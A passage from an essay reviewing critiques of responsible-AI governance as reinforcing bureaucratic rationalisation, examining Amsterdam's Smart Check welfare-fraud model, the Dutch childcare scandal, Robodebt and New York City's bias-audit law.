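Several other critics think that efforts to make AI responsible strengthen the kind of government they were meant to restrain, but they disagree about the cause. Some blame a Western demand for certainty, while others blame markets, experts or the way organisations divide up work. Only the first explanation is close to Mökander and Schroeder's charge that researchers believe social life can be calculated. The differences matter because a remedy for one cause may do nothing about another.

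### Turning uncertainty into risk

Braun and Zanotti (2026), in *Challenging the Cosmocracy of Certainty and Engaging the AI Hyperpharmakon*, look furthest back in history for a cause. They use "cosmocracy of certainty" to mean an order in which people assume a single, stable world and think they need certain knowledge of it before they can govern. They trace this order to the Greek alphabet, which split speech into a few standard units that writers could recombine out of context. In their account, Pythagorean number theory, Euclid's geometry and Newton's physics strengthened this way of thinking, and language models now apply it on an enormous scale by cutting text into small pieces and predicting the next one.

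Braun and Zanotti argue that regulators do much the same to AI. Better information can turn some uncertainty into calculable risk, but no amount of information would remove "radical" uncertainty. The EU treats radical uncertainty as if officials could manage it when it sorts AI into unacceptable, high, limited and minimal risk and requires human oversight and documentation.

Like Mökander and Schroeder, Braun and Zanotti see AI as intensifying something that predates it. Mökander and Schroeder worry that AI works "too well" as a tool of control, but Braun and Zanotti think it also escapes control, since even its developers cannot fully retrace how a large model works. Mökander and Schroeder welcome the need to state ends explicitly, because the public can then debate them, while Braun and Zanotti see fixing the world in formal categories as part of the problem.

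Their evidence is a broad interpretation of history and a few paragraphs on EU and United Nations documents. The part about the alphabet draws on an older theory that learning to read and write changes how people reason. The psychologists Scribner and Cole tested a version of that theory in *Literacy without Schooling* (1978). They studied the Vai of Liberia, who invented a script for their own language. Some Vai adults could read it without ever having gone to school, so the effects of literacy could be studied separately from those of schooling. According to a later summary of their seven years of work in The Wilson Quarterly, self-taught readers and people who could not read did equally well on most cognitive tests. Only Vai from Western-style schools did better, in what the researchers called "logical functions".

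A defender could reply that the study did not test an alphabet, because the Vai script represents syllables, or that such a change takes centuries. But imperial China ran examinations, population registers and a large bureaucracy without an alphabet. Schools and states seem more likely than the alphabet to have spread the habit, which is closer to Weber's explanation.

Braun and Zanotti's wider thesis is too general to test. If AI gives officials more control, that fits the search for certainty, and if AI makes the world less predictable, that fits the paradox they expect. It is also hard to imagine a law that would count against the thesis, since an error limit and an outright ban both put AI into fixed categories. Their narrower claim, that regulators mistake uncertainty for risk, can be tested. It is at least partly false of NIST, which warns organisations that an unmeasured risk is not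 necessarily a low one.

As a remedy they propose "resonant" governance, in which regulators stay open to being changed by what they govern. Regulatory sandboxes would become the normal way to govern AI. A sandbox is a supervised trial in which a company tests a system with a regulator before putting it on the market, and the AI Act requires every member state to have at least one. Citizens would also ratify documents such as the "constitution" that Anthropic uses in training its Claude models, preferably after discussing them face to face. But the imaginary tax system also experiments on people without end. Claimants in a permanent trial of benefits software might vote on the rules and still not know what they were from month to month.

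Hasib and Eko (2026), in *Between Duty and Discipline*, discuss the same UN report, *Governing AI for Humanity* (2024), and the AI Act. They take their approach from the French philosopher Michel Foucault, who used "governmentality" for the ways institutions steer people's conduct, often by collecting knowledge about them and sorting them into categories. For example, if claimants know that a benefits office's software flags unusual payments, some will stop lending money to their relatives, even though the office hasn't forbidden it.

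Hasib and Eko searched both documents line by line for themes from Immanuel Kant's ethics, such as dignity and duty, and themes of "techno-governmentality", such as surveillance and risk assessment. They concluded that the documents promise to respect people as ends in themselves but rely on methods for managing populations. For instance, the Act says remote biometric identification can "evoke a feeling of constant surveillance", yet allows it under some conditions. They also point out that the EU passed the Act under its power to regulate the internal market, which makes protecting rights a condition for selling a product.

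Unlike Mökander and Schroeder, Hasib and Eko think the ethical ideals are sound but the methods undermine them. Mökander and Schroeder distrust the hope for ethical AI itself, because they think it shares rationalisation's faith in reason. If Hasib and Eko are right, scholars who write about dignity are not reinforcing anything harmful, and lawmakers have simply failed to follow their recommendations.

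The observation about the legal basis is good, but the coding is weak evidence. Hasib and Eko count privacy protections as a theme of techno-governmentality, although such protections limit what officials can know. They also treat the Act's warning that software for public benefits may seriously affect people's livelihoods as an example of sorting populations. If a plan for surveillance and a warning against it both count as signs of the same logic, almost any document on AI will show it. In their comparison of the two texts, the entry on the EU's risk-based regulation also repeats the entry on privacy word for word.

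A fairer test would separate the rules that let authorities learn more about people from those that limit what they can learn. The first group would include the permission to process data on ethnicity to detect bias, and the second would include the ban on inferring workers' emotions. The thesis would be hard to defend if the second group were larger and better enforced.

Hasib and Eko want the affected public, rather than officials, to define "acceptable risk". This would change who decides, but the decision would still be about how much risk to accept.

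### Who profits and who decides

In *AI Policy for Whom?* (2025), Ericson, Carli and colleagues blame capitalism. They argue that AI policy rests on neoliberal ideology, which favours free markets, competition and self-reliant individuals. They list belief in a "knowable, quantifiable world" among its foundations, and complain that it turns politics into an optimisation problem in which every value finally has a price. But they think policymakers reason this way largely because it suits capital.

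They support this with examples from law. Privacy rules rely heavily on individual consent, but few people can follow what happens to their data, and companies can profile whole groups using data from those who consent. Regulators fine companies, but a large firm can treat fines as a running cost. None of the remedies they propose would require guidance to contain fewer numbers. The remedies include suspending harmful systems, barring companies from public contracts, limiting lobbying, and building public computing centres, data pools and AI laboratories.

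The imaginary tax system is a difficult case for Ericson and colleagues. It belongs to the state, makes no profit and redistributes income, but it would still manipulate citizens. They could answer that they want democratic control as well as public ownership. That is a reasonable answer, but by giving it they would concede that removing the profit motive is not enough. Public data pools and computing centres might even make such a system easier to build.

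People have often governed in the same way where no market encouraged it, which counts against their thesis as a general explanation. Ericson and colleagues themselves cite James Scott's *Seeing Like a State* (1998) on forests managed for a single measure of productivity. Scott's foresters worked for eighteenth-century German states, and another of his main examples is Soviet collective farming. Weber expected socialism to need even more bureaucracy than capitalism. Capital may still explain particular decisions better than ideas do. For example, a belief in calculation does not explain why OpenAI's framework allows the company to adjust its safeguards in response to a competitor.

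Unver's *From Technocracy to Democracy* (2026) makes the charge of technocracy most directly. A rule can be legitimate because the people it affects helped to make it, or because it produces good results. Unver argues that the AI Act aims mainly at good results and leaves choices about values to experts. For example, committees that write technical standards may have to decide what counts as a fair trade-off between two kinds of error. Taking part in these committees requires expertise and money, so companies have more influence than claimants or charities.

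Unver finds similar problems in two less technical instruments. Voluntary codes of conduct let companies whose systems are not high-risk choose which of the Act's requirements to adopt, and companies that break their commitments usually risk only their reputation. Sandboxes mostly admit selected firms, regulators and technical experts. When Britain and the United States allowed trials of self-driving cars, local residents had little say in how the trials were run. So in Unver's account, experts also make the decisions in the form of governance that Braun and Zanotti prefer. Braun and Zanotti do want citizens to take part, but Unver's examples suggest that experimenting and revising rules will not automatically include them.

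Unver recommends reserving seats for public-interest representatives on standards committees, publishing records of the committees' deliberations, and adding citizens' panels to sandboxes. Unver also recommends backing voluntary codes with independent audits and sanctions. Mökander and Schroeder would be warier of the audits because audits add control.

Unver cites the Act and other scholars, but no case in which wider participation changed a standard. Researchers could look for one by comparing standards from committees with and without public-interest members. If both kinds of committee set similar error limits and accepted the same uses of AI, their membership would matter less than Unver thinks.

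The *Montréal Declaration for a Responsible Development of Artificial Intelligence* (2018) contains ten broad principles, such as solidarity and respect for autonomy, but no technical standard. Its drafters, mainly from the University of Montréal, spent two years consulting the public and specialists before publishing it. In *Responsible AI: Binaries That Bind*, the legal scholar Raso (2024) draws on interviews and fieldwork among people who promote responsible AI to argue that the declaration rests on two false distinctions.

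One distinction is between artificial and natural intelligence, as if either a machine or a person made each decision alone. In the benefits office, the software, old records, a caseworker, her managers and the regulations together produce a refusal. Principles addressed mainly to developers and users therefore leave out many of its causes. The other distinction is between AI's future effects and what automated systems have already done. It lets the drafters discuss possible harms while paying little attention to people whom governments have wrongly denied benefits.

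Mökander and Schroeder similarly complain that guidance on AI exaggerates how new the technology is, which hides its continuity with older bureaucracy. But Raso is mostly concerned with systems that treat people wrongly, and recommends auditing systems throughout their life and documenting their data. Raso also wants "agonistic" rule-making, which invites conflict and includes the scholars of race, disability and technology that the drafting team lacked.

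The distinction between future and past describes the declaration better than the field. Fairness researchers have argued for years over COMPAS, which courts were already using, and the AI Act's high-risk list includes present-day uses such as hiring. Raso also reads one principle rather uncharitably. The declaration calls for the well-being of "all sentient beings", and Raso suggests that this might permit developers to neglect anyone they consider non-sentient, but philosophers usually use the phrase to include animals.

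Raso's account of the procedure is more convincing. Yoshua Bengio, a leading AI researcher who helped create the declaration, described "vast consensus", but the public record does not show who took part or how far they could dissent. Minutes showing that objections had changed the principles would count against Raso's account.

### From accountability to auditability

An organisation can keep a complete record of a decision that nobody can answer for. In *Algorithmic governance and the diffusion of responsibility*, Heilbrunn (2026) describes this as replacing accountability with auditability. A decision is auditable if somebody can reconstruct how it was made and check that staff followed the procedure. It is accountable only if a person used judgement in making it, can justify it and will answer for the consequences.

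Heilbrunn begins with Günther Anders, a German philosopher who in 1956 described a "Promethean gap" between what people can produce and what they can imagine or understand. Anders was thinking of industrial technology and nuclear weapons, but Heilbrunn applies the idea to a bank where a model scores loan applicants. The credit officer acts on the score but cannot fully explain it, and neither can her manager. The data scientists understand how they built the model but not every prediction it makes.

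Heilbrunn next draws on the political theorist Hannah Arendt. In *Eichmann in Jerusalem* (1963), her report on the trial of a Nazi official who had organised deportations to the death camps, she argued that terrible acts can come from "thoughtlessness", a failure to reflect on what one is doing. Historians have since disputed whether Adolf Eichmann fits that description, but Heilbrunn relies only on the general idea. When staff no longer understand how decisions are made, organisations compensate by adding procedures, and staff then check whether they have followed the procedure and stop asking whether the result is right.

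In the benefits office, the supplier documents the model, an engineer records which version is running, a caseworker clicks "confirm", and a compliance officer checks that she did. The claimant can obtain the whole file and still find no one who will say they made the decision and explain why. Power described auditors who check an organisation's procedures instead of its work. Heilbrunn's argument is about how such procedures affect the people who have to follow them.

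Mökander and Schroeder expect audits to help at least when a system malfunctions. Heilbrunn thinks the records can leave each person with less responsibility even as they improve control. He wants organisations to expect identifiable people to question the software and justify their decisions. This restores the discretion that Sparks and Jayaram wanted machines to remove, along with the risk that caseworkers will make exceptions for claimants they like.

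Heilbrunn's discussion paper is unrefereed and uses invented examples, whereas some other critics argue from a real case, the Dutch benefits scandal. The paper also claims that something has changed, which requires a comparison with the past. Weber already described officials as cogs in a machine, and a manager working with paper files could also say that she had only followed the rules. Digital logs might make responsibility easier to trace, because they record who confirmed a refusal and when.

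Still, this argument is the easiest to test. Researchers could study several offices before and after those offices introduce decision software with detailed logging, and count how often staff overrule a recommendation, how often they can give their own reasons, and how often a complaint reaches someone who can change the decision. If none of these declined, Heilbrunn would be wrong about those offices.

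### Taking the numbers away

The agreement among these critics is weaker evidence than it looks. Most of the six works rely on theory or on readings of laws and declarations, and none measures what happened in an organisation after it adopted guidance on AI. They mostly share the complaint that the people affected have too little say, which Kaminski also makes from the study of risk regulation. That complaint is about technocracy, and guidance can be technocratic without being based on calculation.

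Guidance with fewer numbers should reduce the problem if the main cause is a belief in calculation, but make little difference if the cause is capital or the authority of experts. The Montréal Declaration and the voluntary codes rely on principles more than scores, yet Raso and Unver still find a fairly small group making choices for everybody else. Neither compared these documents with more numerical ones, so numbers may still make the problem worse, but removing them is evidently not enough to solve it.

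Four possible changes at the benefits office show how much the explanations differ. Suppose the supplier has decided that its software may wrongly refuse at most 2% of eligible claimants.

| Change | Objection it would meet | Objection it would leave |
|---|---|---|
| The supplier replaces the 2% limit with a written description of the risk | The office reduces harm to a number | The supplier's experts still decide what is acceptable |
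| A panel of claimants and other citizens sets the 2% limit | Experts decide for the public (Unver, Hasib and Eko) | The office still reduces harm to a number |
| The ministry builds the software itself | A company profits from the system (Ericson and colleagues) | The ministry's experts may set the same limit in the same way |
| A named official must decide each refusal and justify it | Nobody answers for the decision (Heilbrunn) | Claimants have no say in the criteria |

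The citizens' panel best separates technocracy from rationalisation because it would take the decision away from experts but keep the calculation. Unver and Hasib and Eko could accept this, since they object mainly to who sets the limit. Braun and Zanotti would want the panel to be able to reopen the question whenever the software or its effects changed. Mökander and Schroeder would presumably welcome the public debate, but the panel would still rely on the assumption they criticise, that a society can count its wrongs and decide how many to allow.

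## Does careful AI governance make rationalisation worse in practice?

Mökander and Schroeder make a causal claim when they say that work on responsible AI reinforces rationalisation. The best-documented test of this claim comes from Amsterdam, where officials followed most of the usual advice while building software to pick out doubtful welfare applications. Passing a bias test helped the project survive objections to its purpose, but the city later stopped it because of the results of another test. In New York and in many public bodies, rules and guidance on responsible AI seem to have changed little.

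### What would count as reinforcement

The best way to test whether guidance makes institutions rely more on calculation would be to compare similar offices, only some of which had adopted it, but most of the existing evidence comes from single cases. A single case can still show signs of this effect. A benefits office might start using software that managers would have dropped if it had not passed an assessment. A dispute about whether software should single out claimants for suspicion might become a dispute about error rates. Managers might also take decisions away from caseworkers on the ground that software treats people more equally.

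It is hard to show that careful AI governance causes rationalisation to get worse. Governments were using such software before anyone wrote guidance on responsible AI, so the fact that an assessment accompanied a decision does not show that the assessment caused it. An assessment that stops a system, or makes officials reconsider its purpose, would be evidence against the claim.

### How Amsterdam tried to build a fair fraud detector

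When somebody applies for welfare in Amsterdam, a caseworker reads the application and can pass it to investigators, who may demand bank records or visit the applicant's home unannounced. More than half of these investigations find no wrongdoing. In 2019 the city began designing Smart Check, software that would take over the caseworker's first screening. Officials hoped to investigate fewer people and find more errors among them. According to Trouw's *Amsterdam Wanted To Use AI To Make Social Assistance Fairer* (2025), the point was to keep people out of debt, since anyone who receives too much has to pay it back. Officials projected that Smart Check would save €2.4 million a year and spare up to 125 people from debt collection.

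Trouw, a Dutch newspaper, investigated the project with MIT Technology Review and the non-profit newsroom Lighthouse Reports. The fullest account is the Pulitzer Center's *Inside Amsterdam's High-Stakes Experiment To Create Fair Welfare AI* (2025). The calculations are in Lighthouse Reports' *Amsterdam spent years trying to build an unbiased welfare fraud algorithm*. The city gave the journalists the model, but it could not legally share the personal data, so it ran their tests on that data itself.

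The city's team trained Smart Check on about 3,400 past investigations. It chose a type of model that lets staff see how it reaches a score, and used 15 characteristics, such as an applicant's assets and earlier benefits. The team left out gender, nationality and age, and tried to avoid data such as postcodes that could stand in for ethnicity. It carried out a human rights assessment, considered the risk that staff would defer to the software, and listed the system in a public register. The city's data protection officer, its Personal Data Commission and the consultancy Deloitte all approved.

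City staff first showed the plan in the autumn of 2021 to the Participation Council, whose 15 members included welfare recipients and their advocates. The council's criticism led the team to use fewer characteristics and to drop age. But in March 2022 the council wrote that the experiment affected citizens' fundamental rights and "should be discontinued". It argued that using the algorithm was disproportionate because only about 3% of applications were fraudulent. The council then withdrew from the project, and the city went ahead. Open Research Amsterdam's page on citizen participation credits the council with "valuable input".

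Two months after the council's letter, the team had its first results on bias. It had run the model on eleven months of recent applications, and experts had re-examined those the model flagged, without consequences for the applicants. The model wrongly flagged people with a non-Western nationality almost twice as often as people with a Western one, and men 14% more often than women. The team also tested the caseworkers, which agencies rarely do before they introduce such software. Their errors instead fell more often on Dutch citizens and women.

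How biased the model looked depended on the measure. Lighthouse Reports gives these figures for the original version:

| | Dutch applicants | Non-Dutch applicants |
|---|---|---|
| Share of all applicants who got a flag | 34.6% | 53.0% |
| Share of all applicants who got a wrong flag | 13.7% | 17.7% |
| Share of applicants not worth investigating who got a flag | 25.9% | 43.9% |
| Share of flags that were wrong | 39.6% | 33.3% |

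The first three rows show a bias against non-Dutch applicants, and the last shows a bias against Dutch ones. City officials chose to equalise the measure in the second row because they wanted to spread the burden of needless investigations evenly between groups. They thought the measure in the last row put too much weight on efficiency.

This was a reasoned choice, but it could still leave non-Dutch applicants with nothing to investigate more likely to be flagged than Dutch ones. The figures imply that about 60% of the non-Dutch applicants in these data, and 47% of the Dutch ones, were worth investigating. A simple calculation, not the journalists' own, shows that if the team had wrongly flagged exactly 14% of all applicants in each group, a non-Dutch applicant with nothing to investigate would have had a 35% chance of being flagged, against 26% for a Dutch one. Whether that is fair is a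 political question, but Amsterdam's elected city council never voted on it. Its members learned of the project only in March 2023, the month the city had planned to start the live trial.

To correct the bias, the team changed how much each past case counted in training. People with a non-Western nationality now counted for less if investigators had found them worth investigating, and people with a Western nationality counted for more. The team did the reverse for people whom investigators had cleared. This weakened the model's learned link between suspicion and foreign nationality, and the shares of wrong flags became almost equal between the two groups. In internal tests, the model was also 20% more accurate than the caseworkers.

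The correction widened the gap in the last row of the table, as expected from the theorem by Kleinberg and colleagues. It also made the model less fair to full-time parents, a group the city had not included in its checks. Hans de Zwart, a digital rights advocate who advised the city informally, warned officials of this kind of problem. He wrote that a model that was fair to migrants overall could still be unfair to migrant women, or to migrant women in certain postcodes.

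In the live trial, a flag could lead to a real investigation. The trial ran from April to July 2023 according to the Dutch Algorithm Register, or from June to August according to Lighthouse Reports. The model assessed nearly 1,600 applications. It flagged more people than the old process had and was hardly better at finding applications that warranted investigation. Its bias had also reversed, so that it now wrongly flagged women 22% more often than men, and Dutch applicants more often than non-Dutch ones. Some of the gap could be chance in a trial of this size, but the city could no longer say with confidence that the system did not discriminate.

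Part of the failure was that the model flagged too many people. This happened because more than half of the cases in its training data were worth investigating, whereas caseworkers normally flagged only about 7% of people. Lighthouse Reports thinks the city could easily have fixed this by raising the score at which the model flagged somebody, but found the new bias harder to explain.

Members of the project team wanted about another year to improve the model. In November 2023 Rutger Groot Wassink, the official in charge of social affairs, told the city council that he was stopping the pilot. He later said that he would have found it hard to justify an algorithm with "enormous bias". The city put the cost at roughly €500,000, plus €35,000 for Deloitte. Caseworkers resumed the first screening. The city had by then measured their bias too, and it promised a report on human bias in the process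 but has postponed it several times.

### Did the safeguards legitimise the project or end it?

De Zwart thinks the safeguards legitimised the project. In his view, the city did "everything that the responsible-AI world recommends" and still carried on with a fundamentally bad idea. Paul de Koning, who managed the pilot, described the effect of the corrected bias test in similar terms: "Because it was fair … we could continue the process." Elisabeth IJmker, a Green member of the city council, worried that the many protocols had hidden political questions, such as whether the city should profile applicants at all. The Participation Council had raised that question early, and the team responded by shortening the list of characteristics.

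But the same test could have ended the project, and the team knew it would if the correction failed. The city also set criteria for the live trial, and the model did not meet them. Other governments had used models without such tests. Rotterdam told Lighthouse Reports that it had never tested whether its own fraud model flagged vulnerable groups disproportionately, and the French social security agency said it had never audited its model for bias. Amsterdam itself had once used a "Fraud Scorecard" that treated gender, education, neighbourhood and parenthood as risk factors. So governments will evidently score their citizens with models that have not passed a bias test, and without responsible-AI methods Amsterdam might well have used a cruder system for longer.

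The defence is weaker on the question of purpose. If the trial had gone well, the city would presumably have kept Smart Check, even though the council's complaint was about proportionality, not bias between groups. Lighthouse Reports' *The Limits of Ethical AI* describes the city as having followed every piece of advice in the responsible-AI playbook. If so, a city can consult the people it will score, overrule them, and still be following the playbook. With a veto, the council could have stopped the project in March 2022, before anyone had measured the bias. It lost because its role was advisory. Its own argument included a number, the 3% fraud rate, so the loss can't be explained by officials listening only to numbers.

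It is harder to judge whether the project would have removed discretion in the name of fairness. Smart Check was meant to replace the caseworker's first look, and its supporters had some reason to hope it would reduce bias, since the caseworkers were biased too. Anke van der Vliet, a longtime member of the Participation Council, agreed that the old process discriminated and said the council had always maintained this. Measurement confirmed what welfare recipients had been telling the city, but has not yet led the city to correct the bias.

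### The Dutch childcare scandal and Robodebt

Amsterdam took such care because of an earlier disaster. Over six years, the Dutch tax office wrongly accused nearly 35,000 parents of childcare benefits fraud. Most were migrants or the children of migrants. Many families fell into debt, and the government resigned in 2021.

The tax office used an algorithm to help choose whom to check, and the algorithm treated the lack of Dutch nationality as a sign of risk. The Dutch data protection authority found in 2020 that the office's use of nationality data had been unlawful and discriminatory. But much of the financial damage came from a separate rule, under which a parent who could not prove that she had paid her full share of the childcare bill lost the entire allowance. If she had received €10,000 and could not account for €200 of her own payments, she might owe the whole €10,000. The country's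 highest administrative court accepted this reading of the law until October 2019.

*Fair decision making in justice with AI*, from the Dutch research organisation TNO, blames "blind adherence to the strict rules" for the harm officials did to parents. This is close to Mökander and Schroeder's fear, since they say that inconsistent enforcement has protected people from harsh laws. It fits their complaint about calculation much less well, because officials would have done far less harm if they had calculated what each parent owed.

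*How Government and AI Cannot Be Allied* (2026), a book chapter, argues that simply adding "explainable", "responsible" or "human-centric" AI would not have been enough to prevent the scandal. According to the chapter, governments expect AI to improve their work because they imagine a bureaucracy as a machine that runs on procedures. They forget that its results depend on officials' judgement, democratic values and who holds power. The chapter allows that AI tools may help officials govern responsibly, but only under democratic conditions and in the hands of highly cultivated administrators.

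This argument is partly persuasive. A bias test would probably have exposed the role of nationality, and the tax office might then have chosen more evenly whom to investigate. The parents it chose would still have faced the all-or-nothing rule, which was not part of the software. But this shows only that a bias test would have been insufficient. To support the claim about reinforcement, the chapter would have to show that such a test makes the harm from the rule worse, for example by leading officials to think that a fair selection justifies a ruinous penalty. That could happen, but the Dutch case cannot show it, because the tax office had no such test.

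Australia's Robodebt scheme was a plainer case of bad arithmetic. From 2015 the government looked for overpaid benefits by comparing the income people had reported with their tax records. Benefits depended on income in each fortnight, but the tax records gave yearly totals, so the scheme divided the total by 26. Suppose a casual worker earned A$2,000 a fortnight for half the year, then lost her job, claimed benefits and truthfully reported no income. The calculation would show her earning A$1,000 in every fortnight, including those on benefits, and the government would accuse her of hiding it. She would then have to find old payslips to prove she owed nothing.

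The government raised false or inflated debts against more than 400,000 people in this way. In 2019 it conceded in the Federal Court that a debt based on averaging alone was unlawful, and in 2023 a royal commission called the scheme "neither fair nor legal". Averaging was attractive mainly because it was cheap. Before the scheme, staff had often checked such discrepancies with employers. One could also blame a faith in calculation, since officials trusted an average over what people told them, but anyone who took calculation seriously would have noticed that a yearly average does not show what someone earned in a particular fortnight.

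Careful governance did not cause Robodebt either. *Responsible AI Governance in the Public Sector* (Gagua, van der Voort and colleagues, 2025) notes that Australia had no specific framework for systems like it and reacted only after a public backlash. Both scandals show how much harm a state can do when it uses automated systems to decide whom to suspect, but they are mostly evidence of what can happen without responsible-AI guidance.

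### New York's bias audits

New York City's Local Law 144 is among the most calculable AI regulations. Since July 2023, an employer that uses certain software to screen applicants must tell them about it, have an independent auditor test it every year for bias by race and sex, and publish the results. The auditor calculates each group's impact ratio, which is its selection rate divided by the highest group's rate. If the software selects 50 of 100 men and 40 of 100 women, the ratio for women is 0.8. The law sets no minimum ratio, so an employer could publish a ratio of 0.3 and still comply, though it might well be breaking other discrimination laws.

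For *Null Compliance* (Wright et al., 2024), 155 students searched for audits and notices from 391 employers and found 18 audits and 13 notices. Wright and colleagues could not conclude that the other employers had broken the law, because it covers software only if the employer relies on the output alone, gives it more weight than any other criterion, or uses it to overrule other conclusions. Employers decide for themselves whether they meet any of these conditions. Two companies can use the same product and have different duties, and an outsider cannot tell whether a company is ignoring the law or is not covered by it.

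A longer search had similar results. Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues (2025), in *Auditing the Audits*, spent hundreds of hours over more than a year and found 116 audits. These covered about 2% of the Fortune 500, the largest American companies, although more than 98% of those companies use software to track applicants, according to an industry report. Most of the audits reported ratios that met the 80% guideline American regulators use. But many applicants' race or sex was missing, and the researchers found that the ratios could often fall below 80% once they accounted for the missing data.

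The missing data can change the ratio substantially. Suppose a tool selects 50 of 100 men and 45 of 100 women, so the ratio of women's selection rate to men's is a comfortable 0.9. Another 50 applicants did not state their sex, and the tool selected 10 of them. If all 50 were women, the tool selected 55 of 150 women, and the ratio drops to 0.73.

New York City did little to check whether employers complied with its AI hiring law. DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026) summarises the State Comptroller's audit of the city's enforcement. City officials had reviewed 32 companies' published audits and found one problem, while the Comptroller's staff found at least 17 potential problems in the same material. Three-quarters of the staff's test calls to the city's hotline never reached the right department.

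Enforcement may improve. The department agreed to most of the Comptroller's recommendations, and WilmerHale's *Don’t Try This in New York City* (2026), a law firm alert from November, describes the department taking a more aggressive approach across its work. The New York City Council's *A Local Law To conduct a study and publish a report* (2026) orders research into how such tools affect employees, which an impact ratio cannot measure. However, the city's own use of AI has a similar weakness. City & State (2026) reported in August that some of the city's risk assessments were still voluntary, and that it relied on agencies to report which tools they used.

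The audits fit Power's description of audits that satisfy a rule but give the public little information. It is less clear that they have made hiring more calculated. An employer can avoid the law by telling recruiters to give the software's score no more weight than the interview, so the law may encourage human discretion, at least on paper. False reassurance is the more plausible harm. When the law took effect, some news outlets reported that companies would have to prove their software was free of racial and gender bias, which the audits cannot do. If employers bought more of this software as a result, that would reinforce rationalisation in the way Mökander and Schroeder describe. But Wright and colleagues concluded that researchers could not tell whether the law was reducing or increasing discrimination.

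### What public bodies do with the guidance

Gagua and colleagues compared 21 studies, nine of them from Scandinavia, of public bodies that had tried to put responsible AI into practice. Audits helped where regulation was strong and the organisation could act on them, but became a formality in a more fragmented organisation. Impact assessments tended to bring some benefit while a system was being designed, but this faded once the system was in use and the organisation cared more about the documents than about acting on them.

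Some of their findings do resemble reinforcement. In several cases, training meant to help staff question AI made them rely on it more. Developers often decided what an audit or impact assessment would cover, while people who knew the work had less say. Gagua and colleagues call the result "code-level bureaucracy", because judgements that caseworkers or managers once made are now built into a model's settings. Buying software can shift judgement in this way without any ethics guidance. But when developers also control the audit, the guidance gives them another decision.

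In a Danish case, discussions among the people involved shifted the priority from saving money to protecting children. This responsible-AI measure led them to reconsider their purpose, which is the opposite of what the critics predict. But Gagua and colleagues often had to infer why a measure had worked or failed, and they do not claim to have established causes.

*Responsible implementation of AI in government* (Peters, 2026) reviewed 24 studies and concluded that ethics boards, standards and similar measures are often symbolic. The evidence is thin, though. Nine of the studies reported partial success, one reported failure, and 14 did not assess the outcome. Eight did not mention any concrete governance measure.

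Symbolic guidance is awkward for both sides. Supporters can hardly count an impact assessment that nobody acts on as a success, but critics can't say that it made the agency more calculating either. The assessment may have made the software easier to defend in public. To find out, researchers would need to check whether agencies with such paperwork keep doubtful systems longer than agencies without it.

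### How often does AI work too well?

Mökander and Schroeder worry most about AI systems that work. In *The Fallacy of AI Functionality* (2022), Raji, Kumar and colleagues argued that debates about AI ethics and policy too readily assume that systems do work. They used reported cases to classify how AI fails. Some products attempt the impossible, such as recognising a criminal from a photograph of a face. Others contain engineering mistakes, break down in conditions their makers did not foresee, or never had the abilities their sellers advertised. People who debate whether such a product is ethical may credit it with abilities it lacks.

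All the systems above fit this argument better than they fit the story of the tax system that succeeds. Robodebt calculated debts that did not exist, and Smart Check was no better than the caseworkers it was supposed to replace. Critics of responsible AI therefore need to be careful with these cases, because ordinary testing might have prevented much of the harm.

Santoro (2026), in *Where is Accountability When Governments Deploy AI?*, takes the opposite view, that many troubling outcomes occur when systems work exactly as designed. He blames officials' earlier choices about what to optimise and which trade-offs to accept, and doubts that reviewing the outputs can correct those choices. His main example is an invented city whose platform gradually moves investment towards high-performing neighbourhoods and increases police patrols where more incidents are recorded. The example is plausible,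 but because it is invented, it cannot show how common the problem is.

AI has become much more capable since Raji and colleagues wrote in 2022, so harms of success may become more common, as Mökander and Schroeder expect. But a more capable model would not have fixed Smart Check. The city admitted that the labels in its training data depended on subjective judgement, so a model that predicted them perfectly would have reproduced the investigators' opinions, including their prejudices. It would have passed the city's tests, and the Participation Council would have had the same objection.

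### Which version of the claim fits

These cases are little help in judging Mökander and Schroeder's mildest claim, that responsible-AI research shares the assumptions behind rationalisation, because that requires reading the research. They support the claim that such work can make things worse. In Amsterdam, a corrected bias test led to a trial of a disputed system on real applicants, and in several public bodies, training meant to limit reliance on AI increased it.

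These cases do not support the boldest claim, that this research generally reinforces rationalisation. Amsterdam ended up using less automated judgement than it had planned, and one of its welfare advisers, Harry Bodaar, said the city would not use AI to evaluate applicants again. Local Law 144 reached few employers, and the worst scandals happened where the safeguards were missing. A fair test would compare agencies that considered similar software with and without an assessment, and count how many in each group went ahead. The claim would have real support if agencies with an assessment more often adopted systems that the people affected had opposed.

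## Is calculable governance worth defending?

Mökander and Schroeder mostly present calculability as a danger, but people who depend on an official's goodwill may see it as a protection. They can learn from published rules what to expect, and they can use a measured error rate as evidence against the state. This defence is strong for rules that people can read and appeal against. It is much weaker for software that learns its own criteria, and it does little to justify a government enforcing every law perfectly.

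### Freedom from an official's will

*Rule by Automation* (Sparks and Jayaram, 2022) starts from the philosopher Philip Pettit's account of freedom. Pettit holds that a person is unfree if somebody else can interfere with her choices as he pleases, even if he never does. In his standard example, a slave with a kind master may do what she likes, but only as long as he lets her. Pettit calls this domination. People who are free of it can look each other in the eye without fear or deference.

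Laws reduce domination by limiting what officials may do, but somebody still has to apply them. Sparks and Jayaram give the example of police who may search anyone they reasonably suspect. Even if citizens voted for this standard and can challenge a search afterwards, it is so vague that the authorities often defer to the officer. Anyone the officer stops is therefore subject to his will, good or bad. A machine has no will, so people don't need to win its favour. Sparks and Jayaram conclude that people who value the rule of law should support "rule by automation" as a more complete version of it.

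In the benefits office, a caseworker with discretion might overlook the extra £200 if she likes the claimant. The claimant then has a reason to be charming and hide her anger about the long wait. Software that applied the £6,000 limit would refuse her, but she wouldn't have to please anyone.

One objection is that software may only impose its designer's will. Harvard Kennedy School (2023) similarly argues that machine learning involves choices that put some social groups' interests ahead of others'. Sparks and Jayaram reply that even a self-interested ruler's fixed rules are better than his case-by-case decisions, because people can plan around them. But they set three conditions: the people's representatives should put the system in place, it should use only factors that all citizens could accept, and citizens should be able to contest its decisions. A bank's loan software, for example,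 might not meet any of these conditions.

Much real software doesn't meet these conditions. Sparks and Jayaram extend their argument to machine learning, saying that people could better anticipate its results if it were transparent enough. But a model like Amsterdam's learns from investigators' past judgements, so traces of their will remain in today's decision even if the current caseworker's will is removed. The imaginary tax system would keep changing its rules, which would make planning harder. The argument works best for a rule like the savings limit, which can be applied with little or no AI.

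Sparks and Jayaram suspect that anyone who imagined a machine sending them to prison would feel uneasy, even if the sentence were just. They think this is because we can blame and resent the officials who judge us, and the officials feel it, which gives us some influence over them and makes the relationship a little more equal. Nobody can sensibly resent a program, and its designer can say that he did not foresee the case. Sparks and Jayaram do not decide how much this matters, and they note that a clerk with no discretion leaves people just as frustrated.

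### Rules that bind the powerful

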